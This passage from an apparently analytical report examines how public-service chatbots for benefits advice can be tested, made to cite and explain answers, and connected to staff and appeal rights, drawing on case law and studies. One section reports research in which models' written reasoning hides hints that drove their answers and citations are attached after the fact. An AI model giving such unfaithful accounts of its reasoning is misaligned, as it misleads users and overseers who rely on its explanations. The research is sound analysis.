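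The chatbot is right on 460 of 500 questions in English, or 92%, and on 420 of 500 in Spanish, or 84%. To find out whether an 8-point gap could easily be chance, staff can use McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 420 questions on which both languages succeeded or both failed, because these don't favour either language. That leaves 80 questions. If the chatbot were equally good in both languages, each of the 80 would be as likely to favour Spanish as English, like a coin toss, and they would split roughly 40 to 40. They actually split 60 to 20. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

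(60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 1,600 ÷ 80 = 20

By chance alone, this figure would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of tests and reach 20 in fewer than 1 in 10,000. The chatbot almost certainly answers this kind of question better in English. The 95% margin of error on the gap is about 3.4 points, so the true gap is probably between 4.6 and 11.4 points.

Using the same questions in both languages makes the test more sensitive. If the agency had asked 500 questions in English and 500 different ones in Spanish, the same percentages would have given a comparable statistic of only about 15, because harder questions in one set could have caused part of the gap.

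A small test can miss a real gap. With 50 questions split in the same proportions (40, 6, 2 and 2), the languages would still score 92% and 84%, but the statistic would be only 2. An agency that reported "no significant difference" from this result would have shown only that it asked too few questions.

ISD's published figures allow a rough version of this test. There were 900 pairs of answers, so a gap of 16 points means that the English answer was right 144 more times than the Spanish one. The report does not state how many pairs differed, but it can be no more than 666, because about 261 English and 405 Spanish answers fell short. The statistic is therefore at least 144² ÷ 666, or about 31. The pairs aren't independent, because the six chatbots answered the same questions. But even if all six had always succeeded and failed together, the statistic would be about 5, still above the threshold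 of 3.84.

The statistic doesn't show why the chatbot does worse in Spanish or how much harm results. To find out, someone has to read the Spanish answers to the 60 questions that the chatbot got right only in English, looking above all for false denials. The agency should also run its check of 300 denials separately in each major language.

The Spanish test questions should come from people who speak Spanish every day. A literal translation of an English question uses official terms that a real user might not know, so testing with one would probably make the chatbot look better than it is.

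An agency could also close the gap without helping anyone, by removing Spanish or letting the English answers get worse. It should therefore set a minimum standard for answers in every language, as well as a limit on how much their quality can differ between languages.

### Rewording one question

The same question can vary in wording as well as language. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, studied Atlanta's chatbot for reporting problems such as potholes. It matched keywords, so its success depended heavily on how people phrased a request. One user with a broken sidewalk had to call it a street before the chatbot would open a case. A modern language model would almost certainly understand "sidewalk", but wording still affects its answers in less visible ways.

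ISD found an example in Utah, where voters should write four identifying digits on a postal ballot. If they forget, officials can still verify the signature. When the researchers asked directly about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the fallback. Voters who didn't already know to ask about the digits needed the full rule more, but usually didn't get it.

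To test the heating-grant chatbot for this, staff could write Dan's question in ten ways with the same facts. One version might be a single long sentence, another might have spelling mistakes, and others might use a regional dialect or say "help with gas" instead of the grant's name. Staff would then ask each version 20 times, starting a new conversation each time. Suppose the chatbot is right every time on eight versions but only 4 times out of 20 on each of the other two. Overall, it is right in 168 of 200 attempts, or 84%.

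Here most people always get the right answer, but those who phrase the question like the two weak versions nearly always get a wrong one. If the errors were spread evenly, each version would succeed about 17 times in 20, and Dan could reasonably hope for a better answer by asking again. If the weak versions are the one with spelling mistakes and the one in dialect, the agency has found a group that its chatbot fails.

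One question can't establish a pattern, so staff should repeat the comparison with a few hundred questions. They can pair each question's standard wording with a misspelled version and apply McNemar's test, as they did for the two languages. They can use the same method to test whether answers differ by the user's name or sex.

### When a tailored answer is fair

A chatbot can treat people equally while giving them different answers. It should tell Ruth something different from a neighbour who earns £1,800 and has no disabled relative, because the grant's rules distinguish between them. The safest approach is to vary answers only according to facts the law makes relevant. For the grant, these include income and household members, but not a person's name, accent or spelling. Relevance also depends on the question. Sex may be relevant to a question about maternity pay, but it was not relevant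 to the Austrian school leavers' choice of career.

Changing the form of an answer is also fair, and the law sometimes requires it. Tom may need a version that works with a screen reader, and someone with a learning disability may need short sentences. Staff should check that the short version hasn't lost a condition, which is the danger Blank and Osofsky describe. Two plain sentences can answer Ruth's question and include the exception for disability benefits.

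A chatbot should generally not guess who the user is. If it inferred from Elena's Spanish that she was a recent immigrant and added a warning about immigration status, it might discourage her from applying for a grant she is entitled to. It could also be processing sensitive data about her ethnic origin, which European data protection law restricts. If immigration status does affect eligibility, the chatbot should ask everyone about it in the same words.

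The harder cases involve extra help. It seems fair for the chatbot to offer Elena a Spanish-speaking member of staff, as long as she can decline and keep using the chatbot, because the offer gives her another option. If it automatically sent everyone who wrote in Spanish to a phone queue, they would lose the option of using the chatbot and wait longer than English speakers for the same answer, so the agency would need a good reason.

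### Keeping other channels open

Even a chatbot with no measurable gap in answer quality between its users doesn't help people who can't use it. GOV.UK Chat launched only in a phone app, which excludes anyone without a suitable smartphone. Others have a phone but little data, can't read well enough to follow the replies, or don't want to type details of an illness into a machine. Atlanta's chatbot handled about 1,070 cases a month in 2024, or 2.58% of all requests to the city's service line, while roughly 40,000 requests a month came in by other routes.

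Older and disabled people are more likely to be without a smartphone. If a British agency closed its phone line because the chatbot was cheaper, they could challenge the closure as indirect discrimination, even though lacking a smartphone isn't itself a protected characteristic. The agency would in any case have to show that it had considered the effect on them beforehand. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled in June 2022 that the government could require foreigners to apply for residence permits online, but only if it helped those who struggled and provided another route for anyone who still couldn't apply.

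Agencies may be tempted to cut other services before they know what the chatbot has replaced. IRS officials attributed a fall in phone demand partly to chatbots, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had never analysed how its debt-collection chatbots performed and could not substantiate the claim. Some people who stopped calling may have found their answer online, and others may have given up. An agency can tell these groups apart by checking whether claims from older people, or from areas with poor internet access, fall after the chatbot launches.

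The other channels need the same information. If editors remove the exception for disability benefits from the grant's web page because the chatbot now explains it, someone reading a printout of that page at a library will learn only about the £1,500 limit. The phone staff, who often read from the same page, may not mention the exception either.

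## Giving sources and reasons with each answer

The chatbot that misled the woman in Leeds did give her a reason, which was that her savings exceeded £16,000. She had no adviser to spot the mistake, and the precise figure probably made the answer more believable. If the reply had also quoted the rule and named its source, she would have seen the words "Universal Credit", a benefit she hadn't asked about.

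### What reasons are for

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) is the leading Canadian case on how officials' reasons must justify their decisions. Alexander Vavilov was born in Canada to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. The Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate, concluding that he had never been a citizen because the law excludes some children of foreign governments' employees. The Court found this unreasonable because the registrar had not dealt with strong signs that the exclusion covered only parents with diplomatic immunity.

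The judges explained that giving reasons shows people that an official considered their arguments and helps a court review the decision. Officials who have to write reasons also examine their own thinking more carefully.

A language model gets only part of this last benefit. It writes in order, so a reason that follows the word "no" can't change the "no". An agency can have the model state the rule and the user's facts before its conclusion, then have the software display the conclusion first. Models usually handle multi-step questions better this way, though the reply takes longer.

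### When the law requires reasons

Even in Canada, not every decision needs reasons. Courts there tend to require written reasons when people have a right to take part in the process, a refusal would affect them seriously, or they can appeal. Chatbot advice can also affect someone seriously, but it normally doesn't involve a decision that would need reasons. German courts expect official advice to be correct, clear and complete. This standard can require an agency to mention an exception, but not to give formal reasons.

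Article 41 of the EU Charter, on good administration, requires reasons only for decisions, and only from the EU's own institutions and bodies. In *YS* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a man who had applied to the Dutch authorities for a residence permit could not rely on Article 41. National authorities have a similar duty under general principles of EU law when they apply EU rules, but those principles don't normally cover a purely national heating grant. A council's duty to explain a refusal therefore comes mostly from national law, which has its own exceptions. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority leave out reasons for automated or bulk decisions if the circumstances don't call for them, though the refusal of a benefit normally would call for them.

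When an agency formally refuses a claim, the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Vavilov* gives a practical test of the refusal letter. The reasons don't have to be perfect, and the person who challenges the decision has to show a serious flaw. But the agency can't give inadequate reasons and then defend its decision with internal records that the person never saw, and a court won't normally supply reasons that the agency left out. A council that wrote "Our system found that you do not qualify" could not repair the letter later by producing the chatbot's logs. American courts have applied a similar rule since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943).

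An answer that cites an authority should also explain why that authority applies. According to Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it*, the Supreme Court of Canada found an immigration tribunal's decision unreasonable in *Pepa v. Canada* (2025), partly because the tribunal had not justified why the earlier cases it relied on applied to the facts. A chatbot makes much the same mistake when it links to a genuine official page without explaining why that page covers the user's case.

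### Explaining automated decisions in the EU

The GDPR gives people a stronger right to an explanation when a machine made the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. When she asked the credit agency about the assessment, it sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

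The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

For the woman in Leeds, such an explanation might be "With savings of £10,000, the answer would have been yes." She could take it to an adviser, who would see the error at once. Staff could check whether the explanation was true by asking her question 20 times with savings of £20,000 and 20 times with £10,000. If the chatbot answered "no" 19 times at the higher amount and once at the lower, the change in savings almost certainly caused the difference, whatever reasons the chatbot gave.

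A credit agency that considers its method a trade secret must disclose it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A council therefore can't refuse an explanation solely because its supplier keeps the method confidential.

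This right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which probably excludes a chatbot reply that someone reads and acts on by themselves. People also have to ask for the explanation, and the woman in Leeds had no reason to think she needed one.

The EU AI Act adds two further duties. Under Article 50, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know by the start of the conversation that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the duty covers organisations that have developed a chatbot under their own brand, so a council may well be its chatbot's provider. The notice may make users more cautious, but it doesn't help them judge a particular answer.

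Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. It applies if an organisation bases a decision on the system's output, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the right in CK's case, this one applies even if an official makes the final decision. But it still requires a decision, so it wouldn't help the woman in Leeds. Its starting date is also open to argument, because Article 86 is outside the chapter whose main duties the EU postponed to December 2027 but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system.

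### Legal grounds, citations and the model's workings

People use the word "explanation" for at least three things. One is the legal ground of an answer, meaning the rule and how it applies, such as "Attendance Allowance has no savings limit, so your £20,000 makes no difference." Another is a citation to the page that contains the rule. A third is an account of how the system produced the answer, including which passages the search found and how the model used them.

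The woman in Leeds most needs to know the legal ground for the answer, because she can dispute that ground or repeat it to an adviser. A citation lets her, or someone helping her, check it. She could do little with the fact that the search had ranked a Universal Credit passage first, though staff could use it to work out what to repair.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. This suggests that the woman needs the legal ground and the citation together. A fluent reason without a source could make her more confident in a false answer and leave her worse off than a bare "no" would.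 The size of these effects could differ in practice, because people who need the money may check sources more or less carefully than participants in an experiment.

### Do citations support the text beside them?

A citation can fail because the page doesn't support the claim, or because the model never used the page and attached the link afterwards. An unsupported claim can directly harm the user. A link added afterwards may still lead to the right rule, but it misleads staff trying to find the source of an error.

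*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write reports with links. Among the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. A user who clicked a link and saw a page on the right subject could easily assume the claim was correct.

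Those rates are probably too pessimistic for a government chatbot. The agents searched the open web, and the researchers treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it. Another language model marked the answers, though people reviewed some of its judgements. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A chatbot that searches official pages once is closer to the lower limit.

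Even a chatbot whose sources support 80% of its claims would not be reliable enough. If each reply makes five claims, and each claim independently has an 80% chance of being supported, only about a third of replies will be fully supported (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). At 98% per claim, about 90% will be. An agency should therefore measure support for each claim by having people open the linked page and look for a sentence that supports the claim.

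In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) studied citations that a model adds after it has written its answer. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful in this way. Training that rewarded correct answers did not reduce the problem, so an agency can't assume that a more accurate model also cites more faithfully.

A study of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, suggests why this happens. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, altered signals inside the model to find which parts controlled its citations. It relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appeared in the question and the passage. A larger model may work differently, but one that relied on such cues could link the claim "your savings are over the limit" to any page that mentions savings.

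Answers can also draw on pages that they don't cite. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined conversations donated by 613 users of four commercial chatbots, and controlled tests of models from the same companies. Search results supported most claims, but a notable share of claims came from results that the answer did not cite. Claims that no search result supported, which probably came from the model's memory, were often inaccurate. The user should therefore get a source for each claim that affects the outcome, and staff need a record of every passage the search returned.

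### Does a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out what influenced the answer. An agency that shows it to users as the reasons could therefore mislead them. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested for such omissions by giving models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern.

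In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions for reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found the same year that written reasoning was much more informative when a task was too hard for the model to complete without writing out the steps.

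A benefits question may be easy enough for a model to answer without working through the steps it writes down. Suppose the chatbot was trained on many texts in which people with savings are refused help. It might answer "no" because of that pattern, then write a paragraph about a savings limit. The agency would be wrong to present that paragraph as the procedure and principles "actually applied", the phrase from CK's case. A program that computes the result from coded rules can print the steps it took, but for a language model, repeating the test with different savings gives better evidence than the written explanation.

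The model's written reasoning can still help staff notice errors, such as confusing two benefits. Each answer should give users a correct legal basis that they can check against an official page, whether or not that basis reflects how the model reached the answer.

### What GOV.UK Chat's users made of links and warnings

GOV.UK Chat's developers first used source links to see which pages the system had selected as relevant. Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that people in tests also followed the links, either to read more or for reassurance. GDS turned the list into a feature called "check this answer". After the 2026 launch, people still said they valued direct links to the guidance, among other things, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

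GDS describes the linked pages as a marker of credibility, but the links are useful only if people open them. Someone who sees a GOV.UK link and trusts the answer without clicking has become more confident for no good reason. GDS's posts don't report how often people open the links, though this would be easy to measure and would show how much protection the links give.

GDS first warned users with a short notice on the start page, then with a separate page before the chat, but neither worked well enough. It then displayed a series of timed messages inside the chat, after which people chose "I understand" or "tell me more". The messages had to correct some persistent misconceptions. Some users thought that answers could be wrong only if they had asked badly, or that information from GOV.UK could not be wrong at all. Others were sure they would notice any mistake.

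After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate, but about one in five still didn't. The share who understood was much lower in earlier tests, although GDS had worded the question differently. In the phone app, GDS uses one of three opening screens to warn users that AI makes mistakes and advise them to check the sources (Government Digital Service, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026).

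The *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* (2025) make users responsible for checking whether answers are accurate. Whatever legal force this has, checking is hard for people who may have turned to the chatbot because they couldn't find or follow the guidance. A note such as "This assumes you live in England" would at least give them one specific thing to check.

### A reply in five parts

A good reply to the woman in Leeds would state the rule and its source, the facts assumed, how the rule applies, what could change the result, and what to do next.

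| Part | Text of the reply |
|---|---|
| The rule and its source | "You can get Attendance Allowance if you have reached State Pension age and have needed help with personal care for at least six months because of a disability or illness. There is no savings limit. Source: GOV.UK, Attendance Allowance, Eligibility." |
| The facts assumed | "You are 74, live in England, and have needed help to wash and dress for a year because of a disability or illness." |
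| How the rule applies | "You appear to meet these conditions. Your £20,000 in savings makes no difference." |
| What could change the result | "You may not qualify if you already get another disability benefit, or if the council pays for you to live in a care home. Scotland has a different benefit." |
| What to do next | "Claim now, because payment normally starts from the date of your claim. If you phone for a form and return it within six weeks, the date of your call counts." |

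A bare answer to the woman in Leeds would be "Yes, you can get Attendance Allowance." It is correct and easy to read, and it might have been enough to get her to claim. But the same words would mislead a woman in Edinburgh. The longer reply mentions Scotland, and it gives the woman in Leeds a reason to claim this week instead of next month.

The format helps even more when the chatbot makes a mistake. If the search had found the wrong passage, the first part would have read "You can't get Universal Credit if you have more than £16,000 in savings," with a link to the Universal Credit page. The woman might have wondered why the reply was about another benefit. The software could also catch the mismatch before she saw the reply, by comparing the benefit she named with the one on the cited page.

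This works only if the model can't rewrite the rule. A model that paraphrased might wrongly state that Attendance Allowance has a £16,000 limit and link to the Attendance Allowance page, and the five headings would make the error look authoritative. The software should therefore copy the key sentence directly from the official page. Some suppliers already make this easier. Onweller and colleagues mention an Anthropic feature that returns the exact position of the cited text in the source document. Copying prevents invented limits, but the answer could still omit an exception, so the software still needs to run the second search for exceptions before it answers "no".

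The order of an answer's parts also matters, because many people stop reading early. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works for taxpayers who can't afford an adviser, tested GOV.UK Chat on tax questions. Its *New GOV.UK chatbot* warns users to read the whole response, since important caveats may come well after the first sentence. Tax Adviser reports that LITRG's limited tests suggested reliability on tax was below the 90% that GDS found overall.

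The screen should therefore open with how the rule applies, including the most important condition. For Ruth, whose income was over the heating grant's limit, it could open with "Your income is above the usual limit, but you can still get the grant if someone in your household receives a disability benefit." If it opened with "Your income is above the limit" and left the exception for the fourth paragraph, she might never reach it.

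Agencies that tell a model to be brief may make its answers less accurate. When the Open Data Institute tested models on government questions, some gave long answers with too much unrelated information, but accuracy fell when researchers forced the models to be more concise. Those models answered from memory, so a chatbot that retrieves official pages may lose less accuracy. A safer method is to let the model work through the question at length, then have the software show only the five parts.

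An agency should also test whether the format helps people catch errors. It could show 200 volunteers a reply with a planted mistake, giving half of them a bare answer and half the five-part version, and ask what they would do next. If 20 people in the first group and 45 in the second noticed the mistake, the format would be worth its extra length. The agency should repeat the test with correct replies, because a format that made people doubt everything could deter them from claiming money they are entitled to.

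## Referring people to staff and protecting the right to appeal

A five-part reply may help the woman in Leeds notice a mistake, but it doesn't put her in touch with anyone who can correct it. She can only appeal a decision, so if a chatbot's reply leads her not to claim Attendance Allowance, she has nothing to appeal.

In *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Valtioneuvosto, 2026), a bill to let authorities use AI for advice, the Finnish government acknowledges that people who receive automated advice lack the remedies open to people whose cases an authority decides. It also expects mistakes to become harder to notice, because Finland's older chatbots tend to miss the point, give a plainly wrong answer or fail to reply, whereas a language model can be partly wrong in a way that few users would detect.

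The University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab's *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6a §:n muuttamisesta* (2026), a comment on the draft bill, warns that automation could turn people away from services they are entitled to. An agency can reduce that risk by making it easy to get from the chatbot to a formal application or a member of staff.

### From a "no" to an application

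The easiest safeguard is an extra sentence. After "you don't appear to qualify", the chatbot can add "You can still apply, and if we refuse, we will send you our reasons and you can appeal", with a button that opens the form. "You may wish to seek further advice" is much weaker because it leaves out the option of asking for a decision.

Some laws already protect people from being turned away at a counter. Germany's Social Code forbids an authority from refusing to accept an application because it considers the claim unfounded. A German chatbot that withheld the only online claim form from the man who rents from his sister would arguably break that rule. In the United States, federal rules require food stamp offices to encourage people to apply on the day they first make contact, and to accept a form with only a name, an address and a signature.

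In 1998, New York City began converting welfare offices into "job centers". People who went there for help said that staff told them to come back another day or wrongly told them that no help was available. In *Reynolds v. Giuliani* (1999), a federal judge ordered the city to let people apply on their first visit. Many of them had received no refusal they could appeal, but the court could still help because the law gave them a right to apply. Legislators could give chatbot users the same right.

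A late application can still cost the applicant money, so the agency should also save the date of first contact. For Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for older and disabled people with very little money, SSA can treat the date of a phone enquiry as the filing date if the person applies within 60 days of a follow-up notice from SSA. Suppose the woman in Leeds asked the chatbot on 3 March and returned the form on 21 April. If the allowance were worth £75 a week, using the earlier date would give her seven more weeks of payments, or £525.

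An anonymous service could do this without collecting personal details. The chatbot would show a dated code, valid for one benefit and for 60 days, and the user would enter it on the form. The benefit's rules would have to recognise the code, because staff can't backdate a claim further than the law allows.

Someone who has a refusal letter needs to know the last day to appeal. The chatbot should ask for the date on the letter, work out the deadline and show the calculation. It should also explain that a new application is not an appeal. SSA's refusal notices once told people that if they didn't ask for reconsideration, they could still file a new application at any time. This was true, but people who reapplied instead of seeking reconsideration could lose benefits for the earlier period. In *Gonzalez v. Sullivan* (1990), a federal appeals court held that the notice violated due process.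 America.gov, which lets users upload letters from federal agencies, could easily mislead people in the same way if it answered "Can I just apply again?" with a plain "yes".

An agency that already holds the necessary facts can remove the application altogether. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the lower house of Austria's parliament passed a law in September to allow "no-stop" procedures, in which people receive a benefit without asking for it. These procedures are modelled on Austria's automatic family allowance and automatic tax assessment for employees. When a payment is automatic, a chatbot can't discourage someone from claiming it. Automatic payment wouldn't work for Attendance Allowance, since the department doesn't know who needs help to wash and dress.

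### What a good handover contains

A handover transfers the conversation from the chatbot to a member of staff. The chatbot should offer one whenever a user asks for it, whenever it tells the user "no", if it has failed twice to answer, or if the user mentions something urgent, such as an eviction or a deadline that is days away.

Staff should receive the transcript, the pages the search retrieved and the facts the user has confirmed. Without these, Ruth would have to explain her son's disability again, and staff couldn't see that the chatbot had missed the exception. The screen should show Ruth's question and facts first, and the chatbot's conclusion only after the official has reached a view. If "not eligible" appears at the top, a busy official may repeat it, and Ruth will think she has the same answer from two independent sources.

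Current services fall short of this. In 2025 SSA put an automated agent on its national phone line. It asks callers why they are phoning, answers some questions and sends other callers to staff. One father who wanted to know how to avoid an overpayment to his son told KFF Health News that year that the agent kept giving stock answers to questions he hadn't asked. He reached a person only after it seemed to malfunction. SSA may have improved the agent since, and one call is weak evidence about how the agent handles millions of others. But an agency can test for this fault by having staff phone with unusual questions and count how many attempts they need to reach a colleague.

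Some IRS chatbots and voicebots can transfer users to staff, but staff answered fewer than half of call attempts in fiscal year 2025. The June 2026 audit of IRS phone lines found that failed transfers were a common fault. A failed transfer can be worse than none because the caller has already waited and may have to start again.

GOV.UK Chat has no staff of its own who can open a benefits file. The Government Digital Service (GDS) plans to explore better ways to pass people on to departments, but has not published a design. Any design would have to connect one chatbot to many departments' queues, and the chatbot's filter for personal details would remove some of the information those departments need. For now, GDS could let users download a dated transcript to take to a department or a welfare adviser.

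### Does due process reach people who never applied?

American lawyers would first look to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) for a right to reach a person. New York City had let welfare recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but gave them a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court found this inadequate because many recipients could not write effectively, and a written statement could not respond to whatever the official considered important. The Court required advance notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to question witnesses against them, and an impartial decision-maker who would explain the result. Recipients could also bring a lawyer.

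A chatbot can ask follow-up questions, which partly answers the objection to written statements, but it still favours people who write well. An agency almost certainly couldn't substitute a chat for a hearing, but it could use the chatbot to help people request one.

Six years later the Court took a more flexible approach. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, and officials stopped them in 1972 after reviewing his medical reports and a questionnaire. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court weighed three factors:

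- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, so the majority assumed that most recipients could manage while they waited. It also thought medical reports were more reliable than the disputed facts in many welfare cases. Eldridge could still get a full hearing and back payments later. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed with their children.

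If the woman in Leeds lived in the United States, she would do well on the first two factors, because the money pays for help with basic needs, there is a real risk of error, and no later hearing would correct one. But a court applies the three factors only after it finds that the government has deprived someone of a protected interest, and she would have trouble showing nearly every part of that.

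In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), farmers complained that a federal agency had publicised disaster loans so badly that they missed the deadline. The Supreme Court rejected their due process claim, noting that it had never held that mere applicants have a protected interest. Many lower courts have gone further. In *Kapps v. Wing* (2005), a federal appeals court held that applicants for home energy assistance in New York had a protected interest because officials had to pay anyone who met the criteria. Ruth could use this argument for her heating grant once she applied.

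A person who never applied is in an even weaker position. The agency would argue that she chose not to apply and that it took nothing from her. Even if a court found that the chatbot's "no" was the cause, she would still face *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), in which a prisoner slipped on a pillow that a deputy had left on the stairs. *Daniels* held that an official's carelessness is not a deprivation under the Due Process Clause, and most chatbot errors look like carelessness. An agency that knew about a false "no" and left it in place for months would find this defence harder to make, but no settled rule makes it liable.

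*Goldberg* and *Mathews* therefore protect people whose benefits an agency is about to stop and, in many courts, people who have applied for benefits. They probably don't apply when an agency only gives advice, but the agency can still use the three *Mathews* factors to decide which safeguards are worth paying for.

### The three factors with numbers

Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 sessions a month and in 4% of them wrongly tells an eligible person that they don't qualify, which affects 400 people. If half of them give up, 200 people each lose a benefit worth 300 a month, or 60,000 a month in total.

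The chatbot gives 1,500 negative replies a month, including the 400 false ones. Having staff review them all, at 12 each, would cost the agency 18,000. If the reviews helped 160 of the 200 people, those people would receive a total of 48,000 a month, well over twice the cost of the reviews. If the reviews helped only 60, the payments would still match that cost in the first month.

The result depends heavily on how bad the chatbot is and on what else the agency does.

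| Situation | Cost of review | People rescued | Benefits in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 18,000 | 160 | 48,000 |
| An invitation to apply has already rescued 120 people | 18,000 | 64 | 19,200 |
| Only 1% of the 1,500 negative replies are false | 18,000 | 6 | 1,800 |

In the second row, 80 people still give up despite the invitation, and staff bring back four-fifths of them, as before. The review barely pays for itself in the first month, which shows why the *Mathews* test includes substitute safeguards as well as additional ones. But if the invitation led 300 ineligible people to apply, at a cost of 20 each, the agency would spend 6,000 on their applications.

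In the third row, 15 replies are false, seven or eight people give up, and staff rescue six. Reviewing every "no" mainly helps when the chatbot is inaccurate. More than a quarter of the original chatbot's denials were false, so an agency with a sensible testing policy would already have stopped it from issuing them.

The calculation leaves out how long the losses last. If each person helped would otherwise have gone without the benefit for ten months, the original review is worth 480,000. Even the six people in the third row would together receive 18,000, which equals the cost.

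It also assumes that staff can contact the people affected. If an official spots a mistake after someone has left an anonymous chat, there is no way to reach them. If only 30% of users left contact details, staff could review those 450 replies at a cost of 5,400 and help about 48 people. That is still good value, but the other 112 would get no help. The chatbot should therefore ask for a phone number or email address before ending a conversation with a "no", or staff should review the reply while the user is still there.

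The proper costs of review are staff time, claims processing and any payments to people who don't qualify. A budget office may instead add the 48,000 in benefits to the 18,000 spent on review and see a loss of 66,000, but the legislature has already decided that eligible people should have the benefits.

Averages also hide differences in harm, since losing 300 may only annoy one household but lead to another's eviction. The 200 people who persisted after a false "no" lost time too, and some of them probably worried for weeks. Jerry Mashaw, an American law professor, objected soon after *Mathews* that the test reduces fairness to accuracy and cost, and leaves out people's interest in taking part and in being treated with respect. Someone may reasonably want to explain her situation to a person even if the chatbot would have given the same answer.

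### Safeguards in five countries

In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It places extra duties on agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, access to critical government services. These agencies must ensure suitable human oversight, and offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". They can use an existing appeals process. An agency that can't meet the minimum requirements must stop using the system unless it has a waiver.

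OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for controlling people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits. An AI agent that decides whether to open a claim form fits this description well, but a chatbot that only answers questions is a poor fit because the user, not the agency, acts on the answer. The memorandum does recognise that AI can create risks when it "silently declines to take an action", which describes a missing "start your claim" button. But its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a scripted chatbot could turn away the same applicants without triggering any of the memorandum's duties.

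*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, compares M-25-21 with the Biden administration memorandum it replaced. The earlier memorandum included a way to opt out of AI, which M-25-21 lacks. The loss may matter more to chatbot users than to other people, since an opt-out would let them reach staff before a mistake does harm, while an appeal helps only after a decision. M-25-21 also exempts small, short pilots and lets an agency's chief AI officer waive requirements that would seriously impede critical operations. Langevin expects well-funded agencies to apply the rules more reliably than small ones.

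Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Departments first assess the system's likely impact on a four-level scale. The system can decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. Departments must also explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

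When an organisation makes significant automated decisions that use personal data, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires it to inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A council could meet these requirements by having its own staff review the decision, so Article 22C doesn't replace an independent tribunal.

Finland is unusual in regulating automated advice directly. Under *Laki digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), in the statute book Suomen säädöskokoelma, an authority may advise people by chatbot only if it meets six conditions. The chatbot must not issue the authority's decisions. The authority must check beforehand that the content is appropriate and the language good. It must tell users that they are talking to a machine, offer them contact with a member of its staff, let them save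 the conversation, and name someone to monitor the quality of the advice.

| Rule | What triggers it | What a person can get | What it offers after a bare "you do not qualify" |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum | High-impact use of AI | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Probably nothing |
| Canadian directive | An administrative decision that a system makes or supports | An explanation and a way to challenge the decision | Probably nothing |
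| UK Article 22C | A significant automated decision that uses personal data | Information, human intervention and a way to contest the result | Nothing, unless the reply counts as such a decision |
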